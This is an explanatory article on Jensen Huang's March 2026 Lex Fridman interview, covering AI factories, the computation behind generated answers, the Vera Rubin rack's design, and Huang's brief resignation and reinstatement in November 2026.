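# Jensen Huang on AI factories and infrastructure in the March 2026 Lex Fridman interview

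## The interview, the speaker and the basic terms

Jensen Huang is a co-founder and the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that leads the world in designing chips for artificial intelligence. On 23 March 2026 Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts a podcast of long interviews, published a conversation with Huang lasting two hours and 25 minutes. Huang had given the keynote at Nvidia's GTC conference on 16 March, and he referred to it often in the interview.

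Most of the first 95 minutes are about the chips, cabinets of computers, electricity and suppliers behind AI. Huang argued that data centers used to be warehouses for files and are becoming factories that produce something for sale, so he calls the new kind an "AI factory".

### What Nvidia sells, and to whom

Nvidia started by making graphics chips for video games. It still sells them under the name GeForce, and Huang told Fridman that GeForce remains the company's "number one marketing strategy", because teenagers who know the brand from games meet it again at university and at work. Most of its revenue now comes from data centers. Nvidia designs the chips for them but owns no chip factories, so the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips. Nvidia also designs the equipment that connects the chips, the cabinets that hold them and much of the software that runs on them.

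"Nobody can buy anything from us," Huang said, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He was exaggerating, since Nvidia has long sold some graphics cards and complete computers under its own name, but his underlying point is sound. Nvidia designs a whole system and lets other companies build the parts into their own products. In a typical chain, TSMC makes a chip, a computer manufacturer assembles it into a cabinet with many others, a cloud company such as Amazon or Google buys the cabinet and rents out time on it, and an AI developer rents that time to run a chatbot. Huang also listed the newer cloud companies CoreWeave and Nscale, the drugmaker Eli Lilly, and makers of cars, robots and satellites as users.

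So Nvidia's sales depend on whether someone several steps down the chain can earn money with the machines. This helps explain why Huang spent so much of the interview on his customers' revenues.

### Models, tokens and the machines that run them

A *model* is the part of an AI system that does the predicting. It consists of a set of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, and a fixed procedure for combining those numbers with an input. When a person types a question to a chatbot, the software cuts the text into *tokens*, units that are often part of a word. The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. A common rule of thumb is that a token is three quarters of an English word, so a 500-word answer takes about 670 runs of the calculation. Pictures, sound and computer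 code can also be represented as tokens.

Developers set the numbers by *training* the model. They run it on a huge amount of text, compare its prediction at each point with the token that came next, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce output, without changing its numbers. A developer pays for training before the model earns anything, and for inference every time somebody uses it.

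Both jobs consist mainly of a huge number of multiplications and additions, many of which can be done at the same time. That suits a *GPU* (graphics processing unit), a kind of chip that engineers first built to color millions of pixels at once. An ordinary processor (a CPU) has a modest number of powerful cores that can each do something different, while a GPU has thousands of simpler units that perform the same operation on different numbers simultaneously.

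GPUs for AI rarely work alone. A *rack* is a cabinet of computers wired together, and the Nvidia rack that came up most in the interview holds 72 GPUs. Nvidia combines 40 racks of several types into a *pod*, which is designed to work as one machine. A *data center* is the building or campus that houses the racks, along with their power supply, cooling and network.

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, search and other programs. If a manager wants to know why sales fell in May, an agent can open the sales records, write a short program to sort them, run it, look at the result and search the news for an explanation. Each step runs the model again with the earlier results added to the input, so an agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers once. Huang's favorite example was OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that consumers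 had started using shortly before the interview.

All of this needs electricity. A *watt* is a measure of power, the rate at which a device uses energy, and equals one joule per second. The interview moves between units that differ by factors of a thousand or a million:

| Unit | In watts | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Watt | 1 | An LED bulb draws about 10 |
| Kilowatt | 1,000 | An average American home draws about 1.2, taken over the year |
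| Megawatt | 1 million | Roughly 800 such homes |
| Gigawatt | 1 billion | Roughly 800,000 such homes, or the output of one large nuclear reactor |

Huang said that he now pictures Nvidia's product as "this giant gigawatt thing", connected to the grid, with 10,000 people inside trying to install it, rather than as a chip. A data center that drew a full gigawatt all year would use close to 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, about 0.2% of American electricity consumption. His main measure of efficiency is tokens per second per watt. Because a watt is a joule per second, the seconds cancel, and the measure is the number of tokens a machine generates from each joule of energy.

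### The order of subjects

The infrastructure subjects came up in this order, by the transcript's times:

- 0:33: "extreme co-design", Nvidia's term for designing chips, networks, software, power and cooling together
- 7:07: how a maker of graphics chips became a computing company, chiefly through CUDA, its platform for writing general-purpose software that runs on GPUs
- 22:39: four "scaling laws", by which more computing yields more capable AI, and the racks Nvidia designed for agents
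- 37:40: what might stop the growth, beginning with power
- 39:17: suppliers, including the makers of memory chips
- 47:22: unused capacity in the power grid
- 52:44: Colossus, the supercomputer that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, followed by Huang's own approach to engineering
- 59:30: the Vera Rubin pod, Nvidia's newest system
- 1:01:33: China's technology industry, Nvidia's openly published AI models, and TSMC
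- 1:15:02: what protects Nvidia from competitors
- 1:20:42: data centers in orbit
- 1:24:45: the change from retrieving files to generating answers, the price of tokens, and how large Nvidia could become

From 1:34:37 in the transcript, the talk turned to leadership under pressure, video games, jobs, consciousness and death. These passages come about six minutes later in the recording because the transcript leaves out an opening sponsor segment. The outline on the episode's page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jensen Huang*, includes that segment in its timestamps.

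### How much weight the interview can bear

Huang was describing products he sells, and Fridman was an admirer. Fridman opened by crediting much of Nvidia's success to Huang's "sheer force of will", and twice called himself a fan near the end. He also thanked Huang for releasing the AI model Nemotron 3 Super, and pointed out that listeners could use it inside Perplexity, a search service that sponsored the episode.

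Fridman seldom questioned Huang's figures. When Huang said that Nvidia had scaled up computing a million times in ten years, Fridman moved on to ask where more electricity would come from. He returned more than once to the risk of shortages at suppliers, and asked outright whether Huang worried about it. Huang said no, because the suppliers had told him what they were going to do and he believed them. Fridman replied, "That's great to hear," and changed the subject. He pushed a little harder on Huang's remark that "we've achieved AGI" (artificial general intelligence, loosely a machine as capable as a person), which Huang quickly narrowed.

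Huang said that he uses his keynotes to shape the "belief system" of Nvidia's partners and employees, so that by the time he announces a product they wonder what took him so long. He also described visiting suppliers to ask each of them to invest several billion dollars. When he forecasts enormous demand, he is speaking to people whose factories he needs, which gives him a reason to lean toward the high side. The forecasts may still be right, and Huang told Fridman that he is "fairly certain" of most things he says in public because other people act on them.

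Huang is a strong source on what Nvidia builds and what he has asked of suppliers, since few people are in a better position to know. He has no such advantage on how the power grid works or how the world economy will grow. Many of his figures were also plainly approximate. He gave the number of components in a rack as 1.3 million and immediately afterwards as one and a half million, and he put the usual load on the grid at "call it 60% of peak". Figures like these need support from a document or a calculation before anyone relies on them.

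People made the transcript, and a note at the top warns of possible errors. At 21:02 it has Huang saying that Nvidia had "just announced Grok", which is the name of xAI's chatbot, and at 31:46 a new rack is "called Rock". Judging by Nvidia's announcements at GTC, both words should be Groq, a startup whose technology Nvidia licensed for a new rack of chips. At 1:00:07 Fridman appears to describe a single rack as containing "4,000 pods". He almost certainly said "pounds", since 4,000 pounds is two American tons and Huang had said earlier that the racks ship at two or three tons each. The "Open-Claude" around 1:56 is probably OpenClaw, the agent program.

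### Huang's resignation and return

Huang was Nvidia's chief executive when he spoke to Fridman and is again now, after eleven days out of the post in November 2026. On 8 November the board opened an independent investigation, citing news reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The directors said they had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets, and expressed confidence in Huang. Two days later the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to conduct the inquiry.

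Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately, but gave no reason. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive and was in charge when the company reported its quarterly results on 17 November.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, the board's chair then said the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but it reversed that position within days. On Sunday 22 November President Donald Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and on Monday the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with Huang's candor and ability to lead and, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, were confident that his return posed no national security risk. The directors added that the investigation would continue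 to its conclusion. Orton reported that Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

In a separate inquiry into the smuggling of advanced chips to China, the Justice Department has been investigating whether several companies broke U.S. export law, which restricts China's purchases of these chips. One of the companies is Megaspeed, a Singapore firm where the woman in the reports was once an executive. Unnamed sources told reporters that the department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness and that Nvidia was not the subject of the investigation, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). In remarks prepared for members of the House of Representatives, Huang said he had not believed the woman was a spy and did not believe he had given her confidential information. He also said that Nvidia had complied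 with export law and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The committee's chair, Tim Scott, said that national security "was jeopardized" and still was. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang apologized for falling short of the standards Nvidia expects of its staff, and said he now believes that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He told the senators that the supply chain is very complicated, and that Nvidia sells its chips to computer companies, which assemble the computers.

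## From retrieving stored files to generating answers

Just before 1:24:45, Fridman asked Huang what the world would look like if Nvidia became worth $10 trillion. Huang answered that computers used to retrieve stored files but now generate answers, and that this has changed how much processing the world needs and how data center owners earn money. He bases his forecasts for Nvidia's revenue on this argument.

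### Huang's two steps

According to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Huang began by describing how computers deliver stored files. People wrote, recorded or drew something in advance and put it on the web. A *recommender system*, software that predicts what a particular person will want to see, then picked a file and the computer delivered it. "That's what a computer is, largely," he said.

Huang describes AI computers as "contextually aware". They take in a question and its context, such as the earlier conversation, and generate a response on the spot. He concluded that this requires a lot of computation, whereas the old approach required a lot of storage.

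Huang's second step was to argue that generating tokens makes more money than storing files. A machine for storing files was "largely a warehouse", he said, and warehouses don't make much. A machine that generates tokens is a factory, because customers pay for its output, and Huang expected them to pay very different prices for different grades of token. Because computers now generate products, he said, computing will take up 100 times as large a share of the world's GDP as in the past, and Nvidia will be "a lot, lot bigger". The comparison helps explain why he expected so much growth, since a factory owner who can sell everything the factory makes will want a bigger one, while a warehouse owner tries to keep costs down.

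### The same question, answered both ways

Suppose someone's dishwasher is leaking. Retrieval starts years earlier, when a repairer writes a page about leaks and a website saves it. When the person searches, software compares the query with an index and narrows billions of stored pages to a few hundred candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, using the words on the page and perhaps what earlier users clicked. The person opens the top result, and the server sends a copy of the page. Everyone who opens that page gets the same text.

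A language model builds its answer one token at a time instead of sending a finished page. The first token might be "Check", and after "Check the door" the most likely next token might be "seal". The model continues until it produces a special token that marks the end. If the person mentioned that the machine leaks only when it drains, those words affect every step, and the answer may focus on the drain hose instead.

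The repairer did the hard work once, and the website does very little work to serve each extra reader, but the model has to repeat nearly all of its work for each person who asks.

### How much computation an answer takes

Engineers call the numbers inside a model its *parameters*. Many large models use only some of them for any one token, and the ones in use are the *active* parameters. A common rule of thumb allows two operations per active parameter for each token, because the model multiplies each of those numbers by an input and adds the result to a running total. For a model with 50 billion active parameters:

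- one token takes 2 × 50 billion = 100 billion operations
- an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, takes 1,000 × 100 billion = 100 trillion operations

The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows as the text gets longer. The rule applies to the input as well as the output. Processing a 10,000-token document before answering takes another quadrillion operations, ten times as many as generating the answer.

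For comparison, suppose a website's ranking model uses 10 million parameters to score each of 500 candidate pages. By the same rule, that takes 10 billion operations, one ten-thousandth as many as the generated answer. These sizes are only illustrative, and real ranking models vary enormously, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion would hold even if the sizes were well off. Huang was right that generating an answer takes far more computation than fetching a page.

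The gap may narrow because retrieval is starting to need more computing power. In his GTC keynote a week before the interview, Huang said that the largest cloud companies were moving their recommenders and search engines to deep learning and large language models, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). Such a recommender still retrieves files, but it needs more GPUs to do so.

Even so, 100 trillion operations is not much for Nvidia's newest machines. According to the keynote, the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack runs at 3.6 exaflops, or 3.6 billion billion operations a second, in theory enough for 36,000 of these answers every second. Real output is far lower, because this is a peak figure for very low-precision arithmetic and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Still, a short answer takes so little computation that the world needs many more machines only if people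 want an enormous number of answers, or much longer ones.

Reasoning models produce much longer outputs because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. In his March 2025 keynote (Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2025), Huang supposed that a reasoning model generates ten times as many tokens and must run ten times faster so that users don't lose patience. He multiplied the two to get 100 times the computation, which seems to count the same increase twice. Generating ten times as many tokens takes ten times as many operations, and running ten times faster lets the machine finish them in the same time. The total would reach 100 times if each token also took ten times as much computation, as it would with a much larger model. Very fast responses also make GPUs less efficient, so the hardware needed may rise more than tenfold.

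A year earlier, in AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024), Huang predicted that computers would generate rather than retrieve the vast majority of future content, and that this would save a "tremendous" amount of energy, network capacity and time. Some saving is plausible, since a person who gets a good answer may not open ten web pages or stream a video. But in 2026 Huang told Fridman that the new way of computing needs a lot more processing, and he pictured gigawatt data centers to supply it.

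### How the AI factory became a product

The term "AI factory" predates Huang's use of it. Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School used it in their 2020 book *Competing in the Age of AI* for the part of a company that turns data into predictions and choices. *Keynote* (Abraham, 2021), a set of notes on a talk by Iansiti, includes the conference's description of it as a "decision factory". The factory runs in a loop in which a company collects data from its users, uses the data to improve its algorithms, makes better predictions and so attracts more use. The Next Web (2021) gave content recommendation as an example of what such predictions can automate. The original AI factory therefore included recommendation software, which Huang now places in the warehouse.

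Huang was using the term by March 2022. *Keynote Wrap-Up*, a post by Caulfield on Nvidia's blog, quotes him as saying that raw data comes in, "is refined, and intelligence goes out". The factory's main product then was a trained model, which a company would use in its own business. Huang also still regarded recommenders as impressive AI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence*, from the same month, he described software that searches a trillion things on the internet for the few that one person wants to see, and called it "a miracle". In the Fridman interview four years later, he called such software "some smart filter".

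After chatbots became popular, Huang began to describe the product as tokens. At GTC in 2025 he said that AI factories have only one job, to generate tokens that software turns back into words, music, videos or proteins. Two months later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he said that what people call data centers are "really AI factories". He added that customers would start to pay for Nvidia's products from their manufacturing and operating budgets, which are far larger than their IT budgets.

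In the March 2026 keynote, the AI factory became one of Nvidia's three platforms, alongside its software libraries and its computer systems. Huang presented DSX, a set of designs and software for planning a whole site. Engineers can simulate the site's power, cooling and network before construction, and operators can then use the same simulation to run it. In May, Huang made the underlying argument again, telling an audience at the Milken Institute (2026) that people first used computers for retrieval and that now "everything is generative".

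By October, customers could order the factory in containers. *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product* (Kerravala, 2026) describes DSX POD, a reference design that Nvidia announced in Berlin and that its partners build. Each unit holds seven Vera Rubin racks, far fewer than the 40 in the similarly named Vera Rubin pod. The builder installs the cables and cooling pipes and tests everything before shipping. Nvidia says installation can take as little as 14 days if the site is ready, compared with six months for the usual method. Kerravala expects the design to suit sites of a few hundred megawatts and thinks gigawatt campuses will still be cheaper to build the usual way.

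### Retrieval has not gone away

Huang draws the contrast much less sharply when he describes how AI systems work in practice. A model that relies only on its parameters can produce plausible but false answers, and it has no information about events after its training. So software often searches a collection of documents first and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*.

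Huang himself acknowledged in the 2025 keynote that AI will retrieve information if it needs to. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he recalled that early generative AI "hallucinated a lot" and listed retrieval and search among the ways to ground it in fact. He told Fridman at 32:26 that an AI acting as a digital worker has to access "ground truth", which he identified as the file system. Some requests can only be met with stored data, such as a customer asking for a bank balance.

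This doesn't weaken Huang's claim about computation, because the model has to process all the retrieved passages as input tokens. With the 50-billion-parameter model, processing 10,000 tokens of retrieved text takes ten times as much computation as generating the answer, so a system that retrieves before it generates needs more computation than one that only generates.

His claim about storage is harder to defend. He told Fridman that the old world was the one that needed a lot of storage. But a week earlier he had told the GTC audience that agents would hit storage systems "really, really hard", because AI queries databases faster than people do. Nvidia had redesigned its storage equipment for that reason, and it also offers software that indexes PDFs, videos and speeches by meaning so that AI systems can search them. The new kind of data center apparently needs more storage as well as more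 computation.

Caching, which means keeping a result so that the machine does not have to compute it again, also relies on storage. Language models commonly use a *KV cache*, which holds the intermediate results from text the model has already processed. Suppose 1,000 customers ask a manufacturer's chatbot about the leaking dishwasher, and the chatbot needs the 10,000-token manual each time. Processing the manual once and storing the result, instead of processing it afresh for every customer, reduces the total computation for the manual and answers from about 1.1 quintillion operations to about 0.1 quintillion. A service could also save a complete answer and retrieve it for the next person with the same question. That works for common questions but not for requests that depend on someone's own files or circumstances, which are the kind Huang had in mind when he spoke of context.

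Huang's picture of the past is also too simple. Engineers have used computers for simulations since the 1940s, and in video games, Nvidia's first market, a graphics chip draws each frame in response to what the player has just done. His description fits the web and streaming services better than it fits computing as a whole.

Some of the warehouses have also made a lot of money. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $198 billion in revenue from search and related services in 2024, and most of that business is helping people find pages that somebody else wrote. Huang told Stratechery that search was "a service that nobody paid for", though advertisers pay for it. A stronger version of his point is that a search engine does not earn twice as much by doing twice as much computation for each query, whereas a company that sells tokens can earn more by generating more, as long as it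 has buyers. But an AI factory cannot build up stock in a slow month as a car plant can, since the answer to one person's question is usually of no use to anyone else. It loses the revenue from unused capacity, as an airline does when a plane takes off with empty seats.

### What would count against Huang

Fridman raised none of these objections, but Huang considered how he might be wrong. At 1:26:15 he said computing would go back to retrieval only if generating information turned out not to be effective. He said he would feel very differently if he had concluded at any point in 10 or 15 years of work on deep learning that it was a dead end or would not scale. The last five years had given him more confidence than the previous ten.

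Effectiveness is too narrow a test, because a cheaper method can replace one that works. Sending a stored train timetable takes almost no computation, and the timetable is correct, even if a model could also write one well. Generation could also succeed completely while using less computation than Huang expected. If a model with 5 billion active parameters answered as well as one with 50 billion, each answer would take a tenth of the operations, and demand would have to grow tenfold to keep the same machines busy.

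The most direct evidence against Huang would be companies giving up on AI agents and returning to ordinary search and software because checking the agents' output cost more than the agents saved. It would also count against him if AI services met a growing share of requests from stored answers, or if the total number of operations leveled off while the number of users kept rising, which would mean that efficiency was growing faster than demand.

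GPU rental prices are easier to observe. Huang said in the March keynote that cloud prices were rising for Ampere, a generation of chips Nvidia began shipping about six years earlier. Customers would be unlikely to pay more for old chips unless they were short of computation. A fall in those prices would be weak evidence against his argument by itself, since it could mean that Nvidia had shipped a lot of better chips. A long fall while data center construction was also slowing would be much stronger evidence.

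## The Vera Rubin rack and why many chips are designed as one computer

A model may be too large for any one GPU to hold, even if generating a short answer uses only a tiny part of a Vera Rubin rack's computing speed. Huang said Nvidia now designs whole racks and pods because "the problem no longer fits inside one computer" (Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, 1:11).

This is the purpose of *extreme co-design*. Nvidia's engineers can change the network, the power supply or the cooling to suit the rest of the system, work that a chip company could leave to other firms.

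### Why one GPU is not enough

Huang mentioned models with 4 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. Nvidia's newest GPU, called Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. If each parameter takes up half a byte, which is about the smallest size in common use, then:

- 10 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 5,000 gigabytes
- 5,000 ÷ 288 = 17.4, so the model needs at least 18 GPUs

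That leaves almost no room for the KV cache, the stored results from text the model has already processed. The 72 GPUs in one rack together have about 20,700 gigabytes of memory, enough for the model and a large KV cache.

The main problem in training is time. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as in inference, because training also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026), a Rubin GPU performs at most 35 million billion training operations a second. One GPU running continuously at that speed would take nearly 11 years.

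Chips used to improve quickly as their transistors shrank. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, smaller transistors also used less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling, so chips could run faster without getting hotter. Huang said both trends had slowed, and that without co-design Nvidia's systems would improve only at that slower rate or in proportion to the number of machines.

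### Dividing the work

Huang said engineers have to "shard" the data, the model and the pipeline, which means cutting each one into pieces and giving each piece to a different machine.

Sharding the data is the simplest method. Each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and trains on different documents. After every step, the groups average their calculated adjustments so the copies stay identical. Averaging generates a lot of network traffic because every parameter has an adjustment.

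Engineers shard the model itself when a single layer is too large or too slow for one GPU. A layer is one stage of the model's calculation, and most of its work is multiplying the input by a big table of parameters. Four GPUs can each hold a quarter of the table and calculate a quarter of the result, but they must exchange their partial results before the next layer can start. A large model may have a hundred layers, so the GPUs exchange results many times for every token.

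A pipeline works like an assembly line. The first GPU runs layers 1 to 20, the second runs layers 21 to 40, and so on. Less data has to move, but if only one batch goes through a line of four GPUs, three of them are always idle. Engineers therefore split the batch into smaller pieces. With 16 pieces, the line takes 19 turns to finish, and each GPU is busy for 16 of those turns, or 84% of the time.

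Developers of the largest models combine all three methods. Each makes the GPUs spend some time sending data or waiting for it, and Huang said that once you distribute a problem like this, "everything gets in the way".

### Amdahl's law

Huang called this "the Amdahl's law problem". Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. The usual formula is:

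S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original running time that the improvement affects, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is the speedup of the whole job.

In Huang's example, computation makes up half the job and becomes a million times faster. With p = 0.5 and s = 1,000,000, the overall speedup is S = 1 / (0.5 + 0.0000005), or just under 2. The other half still takes as long as before, so the job can never take less than half its original time.

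The law also severely limits the speedup of jobs that divide almost perfectly. Suppose 99% of a job can be spread over 10,000 machines and the last 1% has to run on one. Then S = 1 / (0.01 + 0.000099), so the job runs only about 99 times as fast as it would on one machine. A speedup of 5,000, half of the ideal, would require 99.99% of the job to be divisible.

A computer with 10,000 GPUs can still be worth building because Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 John Gustafson, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, pointed out that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems, in which the part that can be divided grows much more than the rest. AI developers, for example, mostly use extra GPUs to train larger models on more text rather than to train the same models faster.

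The formula is also too optimistic in treating the 1% as fixed. Adding machines usually adds traffic between them, so the part that doesn't speed up can grow.

### A million times faster with 10,000 computers

Just before he brought up Amdahl's law, Huang said the aim of co-design is a speedup greater than the number of computers you add. His example was adding 10,000 computers and wanting the job to run a million times faster. This goal is separate from his claim that Nvidia scaled up computing a million times in ten years.

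Adding computers isn't enough to do this. If one computer needs 10,000 hours for a job, 10,000 identical computers need at least one hour. (There are exceptions, such as when each piece becomes small enough to fit in faster memory, but the extra speedup is far too small to close the gap.) The remaining factor of 100 has to come from making each computer faster or giving it less to do.

Better chips can supply some of it. Tom's Hardware reports that the Rubin GPU has five times the peak inference speed of Blackwell, the previous generation, and 3.5 times its training speed. Smaller number formats also help. A 4-bit number takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, so the same memory and wires can handle four times as many. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so in Nvidia's NVFP4 format small groups of numbers share a scaling factor that restores some of the lost precision.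 A better algorithm can also reach the same result with fewer operations.

If chips contributed a factor of 5, number formats 4 and algorithms 5, the product would be 100, so the aim is possible on paper. But advertised gains can't simply be multiplied, because a new chip's speed often already includes the gain from a new number format. The calculation also assumes that the 10,000 machines divide the job perfectly. If they could divide only 99% of it, they would contribute a factor of 99, and everything else would have to contribute about 10,000 instead of 100.

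Amdahl's law also shows why Nvidia can't just keep improving the GPU. Suppose one step of a job takes 100 milliseconds, with 80 for calculation and 20 for moving data between GPUs. A GPU that calculates five times as fast cuts the 80 to 16. The whole step then takes 36 milliseconds, so it runs only 2.8 times as fast, and more than half of that time is spent moving data. If the connection between GPUs also becomes twice as fast, the step takes 26 milliseconds and runs 3.8 times as fast as it did originally. Nvidia did double the speed of this connection when it moved from Blackwell to Rubin.

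### Mixture-of-experts models and the move from 8 GPUs to 72

Fast connections matter most for *mixture-of-experts* models, which many developers now use. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers instead contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. The division between experts is learned in training and doesn't usually match subjects that a person would recognize, such as law or cooking.

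DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. By the rule from the last section, each token takes about 74 billion operations instead of 1.3 trillion. The memory still has to hold all 671 billion parameters, because the next token may need different experts.

The experts are spread over many GPUs, so data for each token has to move between them. DeepSeek-R1 has 58 layers with experts, and in each one the router picks eight of 256 experts for every token. The model represents the token, which may be four letters long, as a list of 7,168 numbers. A GPU sends this list to eight experts and gets eight lists back. If each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, the traffic per token is about 170 kilobytes per layer and 10 megabytes for the whole model. The total is lower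 when some of the chosen experts are on the same GPU.

Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs is called *NVLink*. In Nvidia's earlier servers, NVLink joined eight GPUs, and data going any further had to use a slower network. Nine of those servers contain 72 GPUs. If the router used all the experts equally, 64 of every 72 deliveries, or 89%, would have to use the slower network. When NVLink joins all 72 GPUs, every delivery can use the fast connection.

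NVLink is about nine times as fast in each direction as the network between racks. Tom's Hardware gives the speed of NVLink 6, the current version, as 3.6 terabytes a second for each GPU, or 1.8 each way. The network between racks gives each GPU 1.6 terabits a second each way, which is 0.2 terabytes. A layer can't finish until its last delivery arrives, so even a few slow ones delay the whole layer.

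Huang told Fridman at 30:44 that mixture-of-experts models were "the reason why we had NVLink 72 instead of NVLink 8". He said Nvidia could now put a model with 10 trillion parameters in one rack "as if it's running on one GPU".

The technical case for this is good, but the history is more complicated. Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and a team at Google used them in very large language networks in 2017. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) point out in *Vera Rubin*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, were also working together at the scale of a rack before Nvidia's were. Linking many GPUs also helps with ordinary models, since engineers can split their layers across more GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models probably made the existing idea of linking chips across a rack much more valuable to Nvidia's customers.

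### Inside the rack

The rack's full name is Vera Rubin NVL72. Vera is the CPU, Rubin is the GPU, and NVL72 means that NVLink joins 72 GPUs. According to NVIDIA's technical description of the pod, the rack is a single cabinet 19 inches wide and weighs roughly 4,000 pounds.

Most of the rack consists of 18 *compute trays*, flat drawers that slide in from the front. Each tray has two boards, and each board carries one Vera CPU and two Rubin GPUs, so the rack has 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs. The GPUs do the heavy arithmetic, while the CPUs schedule the work and direct the flow of data. Each tray also has eight network cards, which connect it to other racks, and a BlueField-4 chip, which handles jobs such as encryption and storage traffic so that the CPUs and GPUs don't have to.

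Nine *switch trays* connect the GPUs so that any GPU can send data to any other. Each tray handles 28.8 terabytes a second, for a total of about 260, which matches 72 GPUs at 3.6 each. The switches can also do some arithmetic on the data passing through them. For example, when the 72 GPUs need to add up their partial results, the switches can do some of the adding, so each GPU doesn't have to collect all the results itself.

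The *spine* at the back of the rack connects the two kinds of tray. It has 5,000 copper cables with a combined length of more than two miles, packed into four cartridges that suppliers assemble and test beforehand. Copper needs no lasers and little power over such a short distance, which is one reason to pack the GPUs so closely. That density makes cooling by air alone impractical, so liquid carries the heat away.

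Nvidia puts the total at 1.3 million components, so the lower of Huang's two figures was right. The 36 boards with the CPUs and GPUs have 17,000 components each, or about 612,000 altogether. Many components in any computer are tiny parts such as capacitors and resistors. The rack has nearly 1,300 chips.

The compute tray shows how designing the parts together can speed up assembly. The previous version had cables, hoses and fans inside. In the new one, a circuit board across the middle connects the parts directly. Nvidia said in March that this had cut the time to assemble a tray from nearly two hours to five minutes. By July, it was reporting one minute in its updates on the rollout.

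The power supply is another example. GPUs working on one job tend to calculate at the same time and then wait for data together, so the rack's demand for electricity jumps up and down. Nvidia dealt with this inside the rack rather than with large batteries for the building. Capacitors in the rack store 400 joules for each GPU, enough to supply 2,000 watts for a fifth of a second, and the GPUs monitor the charge and adjust their own demand. The company says this reduces peak current by up to 25%.

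### The pod's five kinds of rack

The racks in a Vera Rubin pod are of five types:

| Rack | Main contents | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Training models and running them |
| Groq 3 LPX | 256 LPUs | Generating tokens quickly |
| Vera CPU | Up to 256 CPUs | Running the programs that agents write and use |
| BlueField-4 STX | Storage processors and drives | Keeping KV caches so that GPUs don't have to recompute them |
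| Spectrum-6 SPX | Network switches | Connecting the racks to each other |

The pod has 1,152 Rubin GPUs, so 16 of its 40 racks must be NVL72s. At 3.6 exaflops each, those 16 racks provide 57.6 exaflops, nearly all of the 60 that Nvidia advertises for the pod. All five rack types have the same outer dimensions and use the same power and cooling connections, so a builder can prepare the floor without knowing which rack will stand where.

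The pod is one machine in a looser sense than the rack is, though Nvidia calls it one supercomputer. NVLink connects GPUs only within each NVL72 rack, and traffic between those racks uses the slower network, so a program can treat the 72 GPUs in a rack as one giant processor but can't do the same with all 1,152 in the pod.

### How Huang organized the company

Fridman asked how Nvidia gets specialists in memory, networks, optics and cooling to design one product. Huang said most companies' organization charts look the same whether they make hamburgers, software or cars, which makes no sense to him because a company's structure should reflect what it produces. A similar idea in software engineering is Conway's law, the programmer Melvin Conway's 1968 argument that organizations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. If the cooling team never talks to the chip team, the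 cooling and the chip will probably fit together badly.

Huang said more than 60 people report directly to him, almost all with a background in engineering. He has no regular one-on-one meetings with them, partly because half an hour a week with each would take more than 30 hours. He also wants everyone to hear about every problem. "We present a problem and all of us attack it," he said. If the subject is cooling, the expert on power can point out that a proposal won't work for the power supply. People can stop listening when a subject doesn't concern them, but Huang said he calls them out if they could have contributed and didn't.

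The arrangement has obvious drawbacks. Dozens of senior people sit through discussions they don't need, and some will be reluctant to admit a mistake or disagree with Huang in front of 60 colleagues. It also relies heavily on Huang, the one person who hears everything. His eleven days out of the job in November were too short to show how much Nvidia depends on him. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, concluded that the company could carry out existing plans without its founder but had yet to show who would decide where it goes next.

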